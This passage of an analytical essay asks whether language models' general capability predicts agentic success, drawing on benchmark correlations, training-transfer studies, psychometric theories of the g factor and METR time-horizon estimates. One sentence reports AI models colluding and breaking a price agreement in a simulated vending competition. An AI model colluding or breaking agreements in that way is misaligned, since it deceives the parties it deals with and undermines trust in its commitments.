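| MiniMax M2 | 83.0 | 69.4 | 76.9 | 16.0 |

Tool-Decathlon consists of long tasks across many applications. Its rank correlation is 0.94 with SWE-bench Verified but only 0.03 with LiveCodeBench. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had by far the lowest LiveCodeBench score and the highest scores on both SWE-bench Verified and Tool-Decathlon. Its rating on Codeforces, a programming competition site, was 1480, while the other three rated models had at least 2386.

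This is a clear counterexample to the idea that skill at short programs determines agentic success, but it is only one model. Without it, the correlation between LiveCodeBench and Tool-Decathlon rises to 0.80. A defender of the hypothesis could also reply that repairing a repository tests real programming better than solving a contest problem does. That may be true, but then programming ability, the supposed mediator, already includes much of what makes a good agent.

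### Agentic work that is not programming

If programming is the link, models that program better should also be better at customer service, office work and running a business. In 2026 the strongest models were usually good at both programming and these other tasks. This fits the hypothesis, but it also fits the view that general capability improves everything directly.

*OmniaBench* (Shen, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models on 644 tasks in simulated business, consumer and employee settings. In about half the tasks, the agent had to serve a simulated user over several turns of conversation. Another 30 tasks, the ones that most resemble programming, required it to carry out a complicated procedure with branches and repeated steps.

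| Model | Conversation tasks | Procedural tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 54.8% | 60.0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 54.8% | 60.0% |
| Doubao-Seed-2.1-Pro | 54.8% | 36.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 54.2% | 30.0% |

These four models were almost equally good at serving users, but two of them were much worse at following procedures. Serving users therefore seems to depend on more than the ability to follow procedures. However, thirty tasks is a small sample, and following a procedure through tools is not the same as writing a program.

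The top overall scores were also close, at 58.5% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 56.5% for GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 led by about ten points on employee tasks (58.5% to 48.1%), but there were only 106 such tasks, so the gap could easily be due to chance.

Shen and colleagues also classified the mistakes that Claude Opus 4.7 made. Of these, 36.7% were poor planning, 16.5% were broken constraints, and 31.0% were failures such as giving up too early or not reflecting on results. Malformed tool calls and similar technical errors were much rarer. Better programming ability might reduce the technical errors, but it would not obviously stop an agent from giving up too early or forgetting a customer's budget.

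Some strong coding models appear to do poorly at computer use. Wizwand's *Computer Use on OSWorld (Verified)*, a collection of published results, lists GPT-5.2 at 8.6 and Claude Opus 4.5 at 66.3, although the two models are about equally good at repairing software. It lists Gemini 3 Pro, which had the highest LiveCodeBench score in DeepSeek's table, at 20.7. But the low scores and the high one seem to come from different evaluations, and GPT-5.4 scored 75 only a few months later, so a poor match between the models and the test setup could explain much of the gap.

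More typically, a developer's next model improves at both coding and computer use. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement reports that the model scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, compared with 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and took about 47% less time per task. OpenAI also calls the model its best for software engineering. Since almost everything improves from one generation to the next, such comparisons can't show that better coding caused the better computer use.

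Running a business requires even less programming. In Vending-Bench 2, as Epoch AI describes it, an agent runs a simulated vending machine business for a year, managing stock, prices and negotiations with suppliers. Each model's score is its average over five runs. According to *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*, a summary of the 2026 results, GPT-5.3-Codex finished with $5,940, GPT-5.4 with $6,144 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 with $7,204. OpenAI had tuned GPT-5.3-Codex for coding, yet it did about as well as GPT-5.4, a newer general model.

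That result shows that a coding specialist can be good at other agentic work, but not that the specialisation helped, since the summary has no score for the same model without the extra coding training. Success in business can also depend on bargaining. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes a version in which three models ran competing machines and could email one another. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it, but Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182.

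### What happens when developers train on code

Training experiments are better evidence about causation because they compare a model before and after a known change. Most of the experiments below use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training makes the behavior that led to success more likely.

Two developers report conflicting results. In *DeepSeek-V3.2*, reinforcement learning limited to code and web search did not improve scores on τ²-Bench, which tests customer service, or on MCP-Mark and MCP-Universe, two other tests of tool use. Reinforcement learning on synthetic general tasks improved all three. In one task, the agent planned a three-day trip with a budget that depended on the choice of hotel. DeepSeek built 4,417 of these general tasks, each with its own special-purpose tools, so they resembled the three benchmarks more closely than software repair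 does.

The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), from Xiaomi, describes reinforcement learning on about 120,000 coding environments. Scores also rose on other agentic tasks, mathematics and general reasoning. The hypothesis predicts these gains, although the report's text does not give their size. Another possible explanation is that coding tasks are simply a convenient way to practise working over many steps.

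"Training on code" can also mean very different things. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) examined which features of a training environment help an agent in unfamiliar domains, and found that the most important were how much information the environment gives the agent about its state and how much planning the tasks require. Coding environments differ in both, which might explain why only one of the two developers saw transfer.

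A smaller experiment found that training on coding examples can change a model's habits on other tasks more readily than it raises its success rate. *DeLoop* (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to stop repeating the same actions, using examples from coding or web browsing. With every set of examples, the model's looping rate in ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, fell from 55.2% to between 33.6% and 46.3%. But the only increase in ALFWorld success that *DeLoop* reports, from 37.3% to 41.8%, came with the web-browsing examples.

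Agentic skill can also improve without much change in programming ability. *Rufus-Air* (2026) trained a model on about 2,000 general tool-use tasks. The model's score on the retail part of the customer service benchmark rose by 9.8 points, while its scores on LiveCodeBench and three other non-agentic tests stayed level or rose modestly. General capability and skill at writing short programs therefore can't be the only things that determine how well a model serves customers.

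Training on other agentic work can also improve coding. Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering*, trained a model on 363 office tasks that involved documents, spreadsheets, calendars and web research, but no software engineering. Its success rate on SWE-Bench Pro, a harder test of software repair, rose from 20.5% to 26.3%. The trained model solved 77 problems that the original had failed and must have failed about 35 that the original had solved, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance.

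The model also ran formal tests in 73% of its attempts, up from 38%, and added about a quarter as many lines of code as before. These changes look like better working habits rather than new knowledge of programming. However, the result comes from one model and one training run. Before the reinforcement learning, the model also imitated 3,000 successful attempts by Kimi K2.6, which may account for some of the improvement. Ritchie and colleagues did not test whether the same amount of coding practice would have helped more.

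Mehta and colleagues, also at Surge AI, reached a similar conclusion after training a model on 1,700 coding and command-line tasks. Its success rate rose on all six benchmarks, including from 67.4% to 82.0% on Terminal-Bench 2.1. On SWE-Marathon, where an agent may work for up to ten hours, the model completed five of 20 tasks, up from one. They think the model already had most of the necessary knowledge and learned how to finish work properly. If they are right, the same training should also help with office work or customer service, but the benchmarks don't test this because all six consist of coding or command-line tasks.

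The most direct test of the mediation hypothesis would be to train a model only on short programs and then measure its performance as a customer service agent. *Hybrid-Gym* (2026) comes closest, but it tested software repair instead. Training on short, self-contained programs transferred poorly to fixing problems in a repository. Training agents to document a repository's code helped more, even though it involves much less programming.

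## The view that the general factor reflects what developers choose to train

Practice at short programs may do little for software repair, yet models' scores on such different tasks rise together. The reason might be commercial. Customers want models that are good at mathematics, coding, office work and much else, so developers train for all of these, and the developers with the most money and data do better at all of them. On this view, the general capability factor is a real statistical pattern, but it mostly measures how much effort went into a model, and agentic performance is part of it only because developers chose to train for agentic tasks.

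### Deep and contingent worlds

Greg Burnham of Epoch AI describes two worlds that would produce similar benchmark scores. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability determines how well a model does on seemingly unrelated tasks, and all a developer can do is raise that ability. In the "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities and raising one does not raise the others, but developers raise them all because customers demand it.

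Scores alone cannot distinguish the two worlds, as a small invented example shows. Five developers each release a model, and each model is scored on three tests.

| Model | Mathematics | Coding | Agentic tasks | Deep world: the model's ability | Contingent world: units of training bought |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 10 | 30 | 20 | 6 |
| B | 30 | 40 | 20 | 30 | 9 |
| C | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 15 |
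| D | 70 | 60 | 80 | 70 | 21 |
| E | 80 | 90 | 70 | 80 | 24 |

In the deep world, a model's score on each test is within 10 points of its ability. In the contingent world, developers train models separately for each test, and each unit of training adds 10 points on that test and none on the others. Model A's developer chose two units of mathematics training, one of coding and three of agentic training.

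The scores are the same in both worlds, so any analysis of them gives the same result. The three correlations are 0.94, 0.92 and 0.74, and the first component explains 91% of the variance. That component measures ability in the deep world but training budget in the contingent world, because developers there who bought more of one kind of training also bought more of the others.

The worlds differ when a developer breaks the pattern. Suppose a sixth developer does no agentic training, and its model scores 80 in both mathematics and coding. In the deep world, the model's ability must be between 70 and 90, so the model should score between 60 and 100 on agentic tasks. In the contingent world, it should score 0.

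The example also weakens some of the evidence for a general factor. BenchPress could predict scores in one category without using any other scores from that category, which suggests that abilities do not vary independently. But the same is true in the contingent world, because abilities there all depend on the size of the budget.

Burnham thinks developers' heavy spending on specialised data, such as practice environments for particular industries, may be better evidence for the contingent world than Epoch AI's second component. Developers would have less reason to buy such data if any good training improved everything. Still, they might find that the data improves other abilities too.

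Progress over time could also create a general factor, because newer models tend to have had more training of every kind. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* tested this on 19 models and five benchmarks by subtracting the score that each model's release date predicted. Release date accounted for 47% to 72% of the variance in scores, depending on the benchmark. After the subtraction, all ten correlations between benchmarks were still positive, and the first component explained 77% of the variance, down from 90%. The strong general factor that remains could still reflect what developers choose to train, because budgets also differ between models released at the same time.

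### The same dispute about human intelligence

Psychologists have argued for more than a century about why people's test scores correlate. In *General Intelligence*, Spearman (1904) compared pupils' results in four school subjects with their musical talent and their ability to tell similar tones apart. The correlations ranged from 0.83, between classics and French, to 0.40, between music and telling tones apart. They also formed a hierarchy, with the subjects ranking in almost the same order whichever one he compared them with. A single common factor would produce this pattern, because a test that loaded more heavily on it would correlate more strongly with every other test. Spearman concluded that the activities shared "some common fundamental Function (or group of Functions)".

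Spearman preferred schoolchildren to university students because university students choose their subjects and how much effort to give each, which he said distorts the natural correlations. Results from students at Columbia University fitted the hierarchy less well. Language models are more like the university students, since developers choose what to train them on. But while students lower the correlations by specialising, developers can raise them by all aiming at the same list of benchmarks.

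Thomson (1916), in *A Hierarchy without a General Factor*, showed that the same hierarchy can arise without a common cause. He used dice in place of mental abilities. Each imaginary boy was a throw of 145 dice, and his score on each of ten tests was the sum of some of them. Of these dice, 109 counted towards only one test and the other 36 counted towards two to five, so there was no general factor.

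Tests correlated because they shared dice. For example, one test used 20 dice and another used 21, with five in common, so their expected correlation was 5/√(20 × 21), or 0.24. Thomson and his students threw 5,220 dice to produce scores for 36 imaginary boys. They then applied two versions of Spearman's check, in which a value of 1 indicates a general factor, and got averages of 1.04 and 1.01. Thomson calculated that it would take more than 1,000 boys to distinguish the dice scores from scores produced by a real general factor. He had arranged the overlaps deliberately, and he concluded only that the correlations could not establish whether general ability was real.

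This idea grew into a theory that each mental test draws on a sample of many small processes, or "bonds", and that tests correlate because their samples overlap. *Measuring mental capacity* (2013) compares a modern version of the theory with Spearman's model and finds the two statistically indistinguishable, although they imply very different accounts of the brain.

*The Thomson Ability-Sampling Model* (2010) suggests a test that does not rely on correlations. If a few factors determine all the scores, then people's expected scores must lie on a line, a plane or a similar low-dimensional surface. If there are more small processes than tests, the expected scores can lie anywhere. Researchers could measure language models' expected scores precisely by running each model many times. But Spearman also allowed each test a specific factor, and these would scatter the scores in much the same way.

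A third explanation, mutualism, is that abilities help one another to grow. van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues (2006), in *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence*, give the example of memory and strategy: a better short-term memory helps a child develop better strategies, and better strategies make memory more efficient. They borrowed their equation from ecology:

dxᵢ/dt = aᵢxᵢ(1 − xᵢ/Kᵢ) + aᵢ Σⱼ Mᵢⱼxⱼxᵢ/Kᵢ

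Here xᵢ is the level of one ability, aᵢ is how fast it grows, and Kᵢ is the limit it would reach by itself. Mᵢⱼ is how much ability j helps ability i, and the sum covers all the other abilities. Growth stops when

xᵢ = Kᵢ + Σⱼ Mᵢⱼxⱼ.

Two abilities can correlate strongly without a general ability if each one raises the other. For example, if they would reach 10 and 4 alone, but each also gains 0.5 times the other's level, they end up at 16 and 12, because 10 + 0.5 × 12 = 16 and 4 + 0.5 × 16 = 12. If the levels they would reach alone vary equally from person to person and are unrelated to each other, the final abilities still correlate at 2M/(1 + M²), where M is the strength of the effect each has on the other. When M is 0.5, the correlation is 0.8.

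Researchers can check a prediction of mutualism by testing the same people twice. *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development During Late Adolescence* followed people aged 14 to 25, and 566 of them took the tests again about a year and a half later. Those with better vocabularies gained more in reasoning, and those who reasoned better gained more in vocabulary. Mutualism explained these changes better than a general factor did.

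Van der Maas and colleagues list three more objections to the overlapping-samples explanation, from the psychologists Arthur Jensen and Hans Eysenck. Some very narrow tests have high loadings on the general factor, although they should draw on few processes. Some seemingly unrelated tests correlate more strongly than related ones. Brain damage sometimes destroys one specific ability, although losing shared processes should weaken many. Researchers could look for a similar effect in language models by disabling parts of a network and checking which benchmark scores fall.

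Each explanation has a version for language models, with a different prediction about a model that has had no agentic training.

| Explanation | Why models' scores correlate | Agentic performance without agentic training |
|---|---|---|
| Common cause (Spearman) | Models differ in one general mechanism for drawing inferences | Rises with exam scores |
| Overlapping samples (Thomson) | Benchmarks draw on many of the same small skills, such as following instructions | Rises as far as agentic tasks use those skills |
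| Mutualism | Learning one skill makes others easier to learn | Rises, if other skills support it |
| Contingent world | Developers pay to improve every skill | Stays low |

Overlapping samples and mutualism fall between Burnham's two worlds. Neither requires a single underlying ability, but in both, training for one task can improve performance on another without extra training.

*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* tries to test whether the factor reflects a shared mechanism or only the particular models that developers released. It subtracts the first component and checks whether the same benchmarks cluster together in two successive periods. The results were mixed. After the subtraction, scores in competition mathematics and graduate-level science correlated at 0.92 in the first period but only 0.13 in the second, while several negative correlations persisted.

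The negative correlations are weak evidence of lasting trade-offs between skills. Subtracting a component that weights five tests almost equally forces each model's remaining scores to sum to nearly zero. This alone produces an average correlation of about −0.25, close to the −0.24 observed across all 19 models. The samples were also small, with no more than eight models in each period.

### Achievement or intelligence

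In their title, Ilić and Gignac raise a related doubt about whether their general factor indicates intelligence or achievement. Achievement is what someone has learned to do, whereas intelligence, as they use the word, must be demonstrated on new problems. A student who has practised every past paper may get a high mark without being able to solve an unfamiliar problem.

They draw on an argument by the psychologist Douglas Detterman about Watson, the IBM system that beat two champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. IBM had designed Watson for that quiz, so Detterman doubted that winning showed intelligence. He proposed a two-stage challenge using new intelligence tests written by experts. In the first stage, programmers could give the system data and algorithms suited to the tests. In the second, it could use only what it already had, and only success at that stage would count as intelligence.

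Ilić and Gignac think language models may partly meet the harder standard, because developers know they should not train on the benchmarks. But a model can be trained on thousands of similar questions without seeing the exact ones in the benchmark. Ilić and Gignac also note that models often fail to apply what they have learned to new problems, and they leave open whether the general factor reflects achievement or intelligence.

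A model that has learned to write code, read documents and handle common errors can use these skills as an agent, whether or not they amount to intelligence. The distinction between achievement and intelligence matters most when a task is unlike anything in training. If the factor measures achievement, a high score is weak evidence of how well the model will cope with unfamiliar tools or an unexpected obstacle.

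### Benchmarks shaped by the models they test

Developers' choices could also affect the factor through the benchmarks. Gregory Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, points out that people design and use benchmarks to distinguish between current models and those expected soon. A test that all models pass or all models fail does little to distinguish them, so new tests tend to measure whatever the latest models are improving at. A capability index built from these tests gives more weight to the models' strengths.

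Lewis applies this to 2024, when progress on the ECI seemed to speed up. Developers began releasing models that reason at length before answering, and around the same time many new benchmarks appeared, mostly in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning. In the ECI's formula, benchmarks from 2024 onwards have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as older ones on average, so they separate models of similar strength more sharply. Progress may have seemed faster partly because the tests had become better suited to the new models.

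METR's time horizons also show faster progress from 2024, but Lewis argues that this may be the same artefact rather than independent confirmation. METR's collection combines a set of very short tasks with sets of longer ones, and models' progress sped up at about the point where the short tasks run out. Longer tasks probably separate models more sharply because small differences in per-step reliability compound. A model that succeeds at each step 90% of the time completes ten steps in a row 35% of the time, while one that succeeds 95% of the time completes them 60% of the time.

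Lewis calls this evidence far from conclusive. The newer benchmarks might really be sharper, and the ECI's formula might correctly account for that. Older benchmarks might also have shallow slopes only because most models now score near their ceilings. However, WeirdML, a single benchmark with a shallow slope, shows no acceleration, which fits his explanation.

Even if Lewis is right about 2024, the artefact would not explain why the same models tend to lead on both exams and agentic tasks, because stretching a scale changes the gaps between models but not their order. Lewis accepts that the order is more trustworthy than the gaps. Tilting an index towards coding, however, can change the order by moving a strong coding model past a rival. A high rank correlation between the ECI and an agentic benchmark could therefore come partly from benchmark designers favouring the same skills in both.

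### The case for cheap, general gains

The history of pre-training is the best argument against the contingent world. In pre-training, a model learns to predict the next fragment of text, often a word, in a huge collection, much of it from the web. Researchers had built specialised systems for language tasks such as translation and answering questions. As Burnham acknowledges, models trained on fairly unselected web text then overtook these systems on one task after another. The models' developers did not have to work on each improvement separately.

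The correlation between model size and the general factor is further evidence that one investment can improve many abilities. In Ilić and Gignac's data, the number of parameters correlated at 0.54 with the general factor but only 0.11 with the narrower factor for knowledge and reading. If larger models had merely memorised more facts, one might expect size to correlate more strongly with the narrower factor. But the gap is smaller with rank correlations (0.62 against 0.42). Developers who can afford a larger model can also usually afford better data, so size may not explain the whole correlation.

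Later training can also have broad effects. *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments Reveal How Data, Layer, and Training Factors Shape* (2025) trained models on example answers in English only. Models that gained more on the English version of MMLU also tended to gain more on the Japanese and Chinese versions. The similarity between a training set and a test correlated at only 0.11 with the improvement, explaining about 1% of the variance. If the general factor reflects what developers choose to train, training sets should help most on the tests they resemble. But the study measured similarity of meaning between texts, which may miss similarity in the skills they require. A translated exam also still tests much the same knowledge.

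People who favour the contingent view can reply that web text contains practice material for almost every language task, so developers could train many separate abilities at once using examples other people had already written. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) supports this reply. Its method scores a sample of documents by their similarity to benchmark questions, trains a classifier on those scores to score the whole collection, and selects training data by score. Pre-training can therefore target particular tests, and the choice of documents affects which abilities improve.

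The same reply suggests that agentic skill may take more effort to train than most skills. The web contains plenty of finished code and reports, but relatively few complete records of someone choosing a tool, reading the result, noticing a mistake and trying again. Pre-training could therefore teach exam skills with little extra effort, while developers would have to train agentic skills separately.

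### What each world predicts for agents

In the deep world, agentic performance should rise with general capability even if nobody trains for it, whereas in the contingent world it should lag until developers invest in training it. The leading developers now do, so rising agentic scores in ordinary benchmark tables are consistent with both worlds. Burnham expects capabilities to keep improving broadly even in the contingent world, as long as investment continues, but with little help from generalisation.

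Older models give a better comparison. GPT-4 and Claude 2 came out in 2023, probably before developers trained heavily on agentic tasks, and Ruan and colleagues predicted their agentic scores well from exam scores. This favours the deep world, but it rests on three predictions.

Training a model in one domain and testing it in others is a more direct test. The results so far contradict both the view that every ability needs separate work and the view that all effective training raises a single ability. Practice at office work improved software repair, but DeepSeek's training on code and web search did not improve customer service. Both results would be explained if tasks draw on overlapping samples of small skills, since two tasks could then share many skills or only a few.

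The amount of agentic training a model needs may be what matters in practice. Researchers could take several models that differ in general capability but have had no agentic training, give each the same small amount, and compare their progress. If the more capable models learned much faster, general capability would make agentic skill easy to add, even if it did not produce that skill by itself. Leaving out agentic training would then be a weak safeguard for a developer who wanted a capable system without agentic skill, because someone else could add the skill with little training.

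*Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) reports one such experiment in mathematics. It gave each model some practice on a benchmark before testing it, so that models already familiar with that type of question lost their advantage. The models' order on GSM8K originally differed a lot from their order on MathQA, another set of mathematics problems, but the two orders agreed much better after practice. Some apparent differences in ability were therefore differences in familiarity. However, the two benchmarks are closely related, and nobody has shown that a little practice would also make agentic scores agree better with exam scores.

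Burnham proposes testing models on something unusual that they could not have seen in training, and checking whether the scores follow the general factor, much like the harder stage of Detterman's challenge. The scores should follow the factor in the deep world but not in the contingent world, where no developer would have chosen to train that ability. The closest existing test is the set of visual pattern puzzles that Haznitrama and colleagues gave to ten models, and those scores barely correlated with ordinary benchmarks. But it is hard to know what is unusual for a model when its training data are secret. Burnham also suspects that benchmarks attract more attention when the best models do badly on them, so the best-known unusual tests may make the general factor look weaker than it is.

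## Whether general capability predicts the length of tasks an agent can finish

Most agentic benchmarks report the share of tasks a model completes, which depends on how hard the designers made the tasks. A time horizon is easier to interpret because it measures the length of tasks a model can complete by how long they take humans. If agentic success follows from general capability, a model's scores on ordinary benchmarks should predict its time horizon. Researchers have tested this on models METR had already measured, and one forecaster tested it on two models before METR published its results.

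### How METR estimates a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks, most of them in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script, take a person a few seconds. Writing a program that converts data from one format to another, when the programmer has to infer the rules from examples, takes just under an hour. The longest take up to 30 hours.

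The estimate has three steps:

1. Skilled professionals who are new to the task attempt it against the clock. Its length is the geometric mean of the successful times, an average in which one very slow person counts for less. Kwa and colleagues collected more than 800 attempts, totalling 2,529 hours, and used researchers' estimates for 21 tasks.
2. The model attempts each task about eight times in a harness (METR now uses six attempts). Every attempt counts as a success or a failure, and tasks with a continuous score have a pass mark based on human performance.
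3. A curve relates the model's chance of success to the length of the task.

The curve is

chance of success = σ(β(log h − log t)).

Here t is the length of the task, h is the model's 50% horizon, and β sets how quickly success becomes less likely as tasks get longer. This is close to the Rasch model, except that a task's difficulty comes from how long humans need to complete it rather than from the models' results.

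With logarithms to base 2, β averages about 0.6 on these tasks, according to METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*, from July 2025. Each doubling of a task's length then multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8. A model with a two-hour horizon would have these chances:

| Length of task | 30 minutes | 1 hour | 2 hours | 4 hours | 8 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 77% | 65% | 50% | 35% | 23% |

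The same curve gives the 80% horizon. σ equals 0.8 when β(log h − log t) is 1.39, so with β = 0.6 the task must be 1.39/0.6, or 2.3, doublings shorter than the 50% horizon, which makes it about a fifth as long. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) lists METR's figures for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%, a ratio of 5.5.

A horizon of two hours refers to how long tasks take people, and agents are usually several times faster on the tasks they complete. Success also varies among tasks of similar length. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Much of what makes a task hard for a model is therefore unrelated to its length.

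The relation between task length and difficulty is also uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly changed among tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes, but outside that range it rose almost linearly with the logarithm of human time. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one therefore takes much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

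Time horizons also depend on which humans are timed. When Kwa and colleagues timed people on problems in METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. METR's horizons are based on how long a task takes a capable newcomer, which can be far longer than it would take an experienced colleague.

### The latest horizons and their uncertainty

The uncertainty has grown along with the horizons. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. For Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, the estimate was about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the task suite has few very long tasks, that the human times for many of those were guessed rather than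 measured, and that the best models now complete nearly everything else.

Tasks were already scarce at shorter lengths. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the best models of 2025 had horizons between one and four hours, and METR had only 14 tasks in that range. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on almost 60% of attempts at one- to two-hour tasks, but its estimated horizon was 59 minutes because it failed every two- to four-hour task. There were about six of those, mostly cybersecurity puzzles.

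Errors in the human times add to the uncertainty. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that accounting for people's failed attempts lengthens horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would lengthen or shorten them by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, because such errors move most models' horizons together. Comparisons between models are therefore more reliable than any one model's horizon in hours.

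In May 2026 METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. In September, METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 mainly from information supplied by Anthropic, including the model's scores on 212 benchmarks, and ran only a few tests of its own. Without enough hard tasks, METR had to judge a model's agentic competence partly from its other scores.

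In November 2026, METR published a new round of measurements that included much longer tasks, described in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks that models can finish is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

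### Predicting horizons from general capability

Ho and colleagues tested whether their single capability number predicts METR's horizons. About 26 models appear in both datasets. They fit a straight line between capability and the logarithm of the horizon on a random 60% of these models, then checked it on the other 40%. R² was 0.85, so capability accounted for most of the variation in log horizons.

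Single benchmarks were usually worse predictors. Of the 38 in the dataset, 18 had at least five models in common with METR's data, and their median R² was 0.62. The R² was 0.75 for GPQA Diamond and 0.97 for FrontierMath, but the FrontierMath figure is based on only about ten models, and with so few a very high R² can easily arise by chance.

Predictions from SWE-bench Verified scores had a negative R², meaning they were worse than guessing the average horizon every time. A small sample is a more likely explanation than a lack of any relationship between skill at repairing software and performance on METR's tasks, many of which are software engineering. If 13 models had results on both, for example, the check would have used only about five of them, and one badly predicted model could have made R² negative.

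The fitted formula is

horizon in minutes = exp(3.69C − 4.58),

where C is the model's capability. For GPT-5, C is 2.65, so the exponent is 3.69 × 2.65 − 4.58 = 5.20, and the predicted horizon is 181 minutes. GPT-4o, with a capability of 1.77, gets 7 minutes. Each extra 0.1 of capability lengthens the horizon by about 45%.

| Model | Capability | Predicted horizon (minutes) | METR's measurement (minutes) |
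|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2.65 | 181 | 137 |
| Grok 4 | 2.51 | 108 | 110 |
| o3 | 2.51 | 108 | 92 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2.22 | 37 | 59 |

The largest error is a factor of 1.6, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. That is good for a quantity that ranges from seconds to hours, and no worse than the uncertainty in the measurements. METR's own figures for o3 differ, for example, with Kwa and colleagues giving about 110 minutes rather than 92. But some of these models may have been used to fit the line, which would make the predictions look more accurate than they are.

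The errors matter more when comparing two models. According to the formula, GPT-5's horizon should be 4.9 times as long as Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, but METR found it was only 2.3 times as long. Ho and colleagues found a similar pattern on SWE-bench Verified, where Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than its capability predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. They see this as weak evidence that Anthropic optimises its models more heavily for code.

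A time horizon may also be more like an ordinary benchmark score than its units suggest. *How to game the METR plot* reproduced the growth in horizons from each model's average success rate alone, ignoring which tasks it completed. In the discussion that followed, one commenter gave average scores of 66% for o3, 70% for GPT-5 and 75% for Claude Opus 4.5, a nine-point rise that corresponds to a threefold increase in the horizon. A METR employee replied that other curves give the same exponential trend, because task lengths are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale and average scores rise steadily. The regression is therefore much like a correlation between a general index and another agentic benchmark.

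GPT-6 Astra is a harder test because it came out about a year after Ho and colleagues fitted the formula. Lee gives its ECI as 166 in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. The formula uses an older scale, on which GPT-5 scores 2.65 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 1.81 or 1.97, depending on the version. On the ECI, they score 150 and 130. If we use these scores to convert between the scales, GPT-6 Astra scores about 3.2 to 3.3 on the older one, and the formula predicts a horizon of 22 to 36 hours.

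A working week is about 40 hours, so the prediction is close, even though the formula was fitted to models with horizons of a few hours or less. The conversion is rough, though, because Epoch AI has changed both the benchmarks in the index and how it calculates the index. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) describes the newer calculation.

### A forecast for two models

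In February 2026 a member of an online forum tried to predict the time horizons of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex. The forecaster extended the ECI with four benchmarks that developers had reported for recent models, and estimated capability from ten benchmarks that tested either agentic tasks or difficult reasoning. The forecaster then converted capability into a time horizon using a regression on eight models from 2025, giving more weight to the stronger models.

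The two new models had only one benchmark in common, Terminal-Bench 2.0, on which GPT-5.3-Codex scored 65% and Opus 4.6 scored 63%. But Opus 4.6 also had an extremely high score on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles rated as the hardest test in the index, so its forecast horizon was far longer than GPT-5.3-Codex's. The forecaster guessed that the true horizons were closer together, because developers may choose to publish the scores that make their models look good.

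| | GPT-5.3-Codex (hours) | Claude Opus 4.6 (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Average guess of the forecaster's followers | 8.7 | 7.9 |
| Forecaster's adjusted guess | 8.25 | 8.7 |
| METR's measurement | about 6.5 | about 12 |

The measurement for GPT-5.3-Codex comes from Aigazine, a news site, and the one for Opus 4.6 comes from Cotra. They may not be perfectly comparable, because METR corrected a mistake in its calculations in early March and the GPT-5.3-Codex figure seems to predate the correction.

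The adjusted guess was about 27% too high for GPT-5.3-Codex and 28% too low for Opus 4.6. Both it and the unadjusted index ranked the models correctly, but the followers did not. The index's large gap between the models was more accurate than the forecaster's small one.

That success lasted only until the next data update, when the forecaster added the long list of scores Google had released with Gemini 3.1 Pro, including a very high one on ARC-AGI-2. The new scores lowered the index's difficulty estimate for ARC-AGI-2 and raised its estimate for SWE-Bench Pro. GPT-5.3-Codex moved slightly ahead of Opus 4.6, although neither model had any new scores. An index that can reverse its ranking of two models because of a third model's scores is too unstable to show which of the two is the better agent.

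METR's measurements are too imprecise to show which forecast in the table is most accurate. The confidence interval for Opus 4.6 contains all of the forecasts and is wide enough to include both 6 and 60 hours.

### Agentic benchmarks inside the index

These predictions succeed partly because the index already contains agentic benchmarks, the same circularity that affects the correlation between *Messier* and the ECI. The problem is worse in the forum forecast. All three benchmarks available for GPT-5.3-Codex were agentic, so the forecast for that model would have been just as good even if general capability were unrelated to agentic success.

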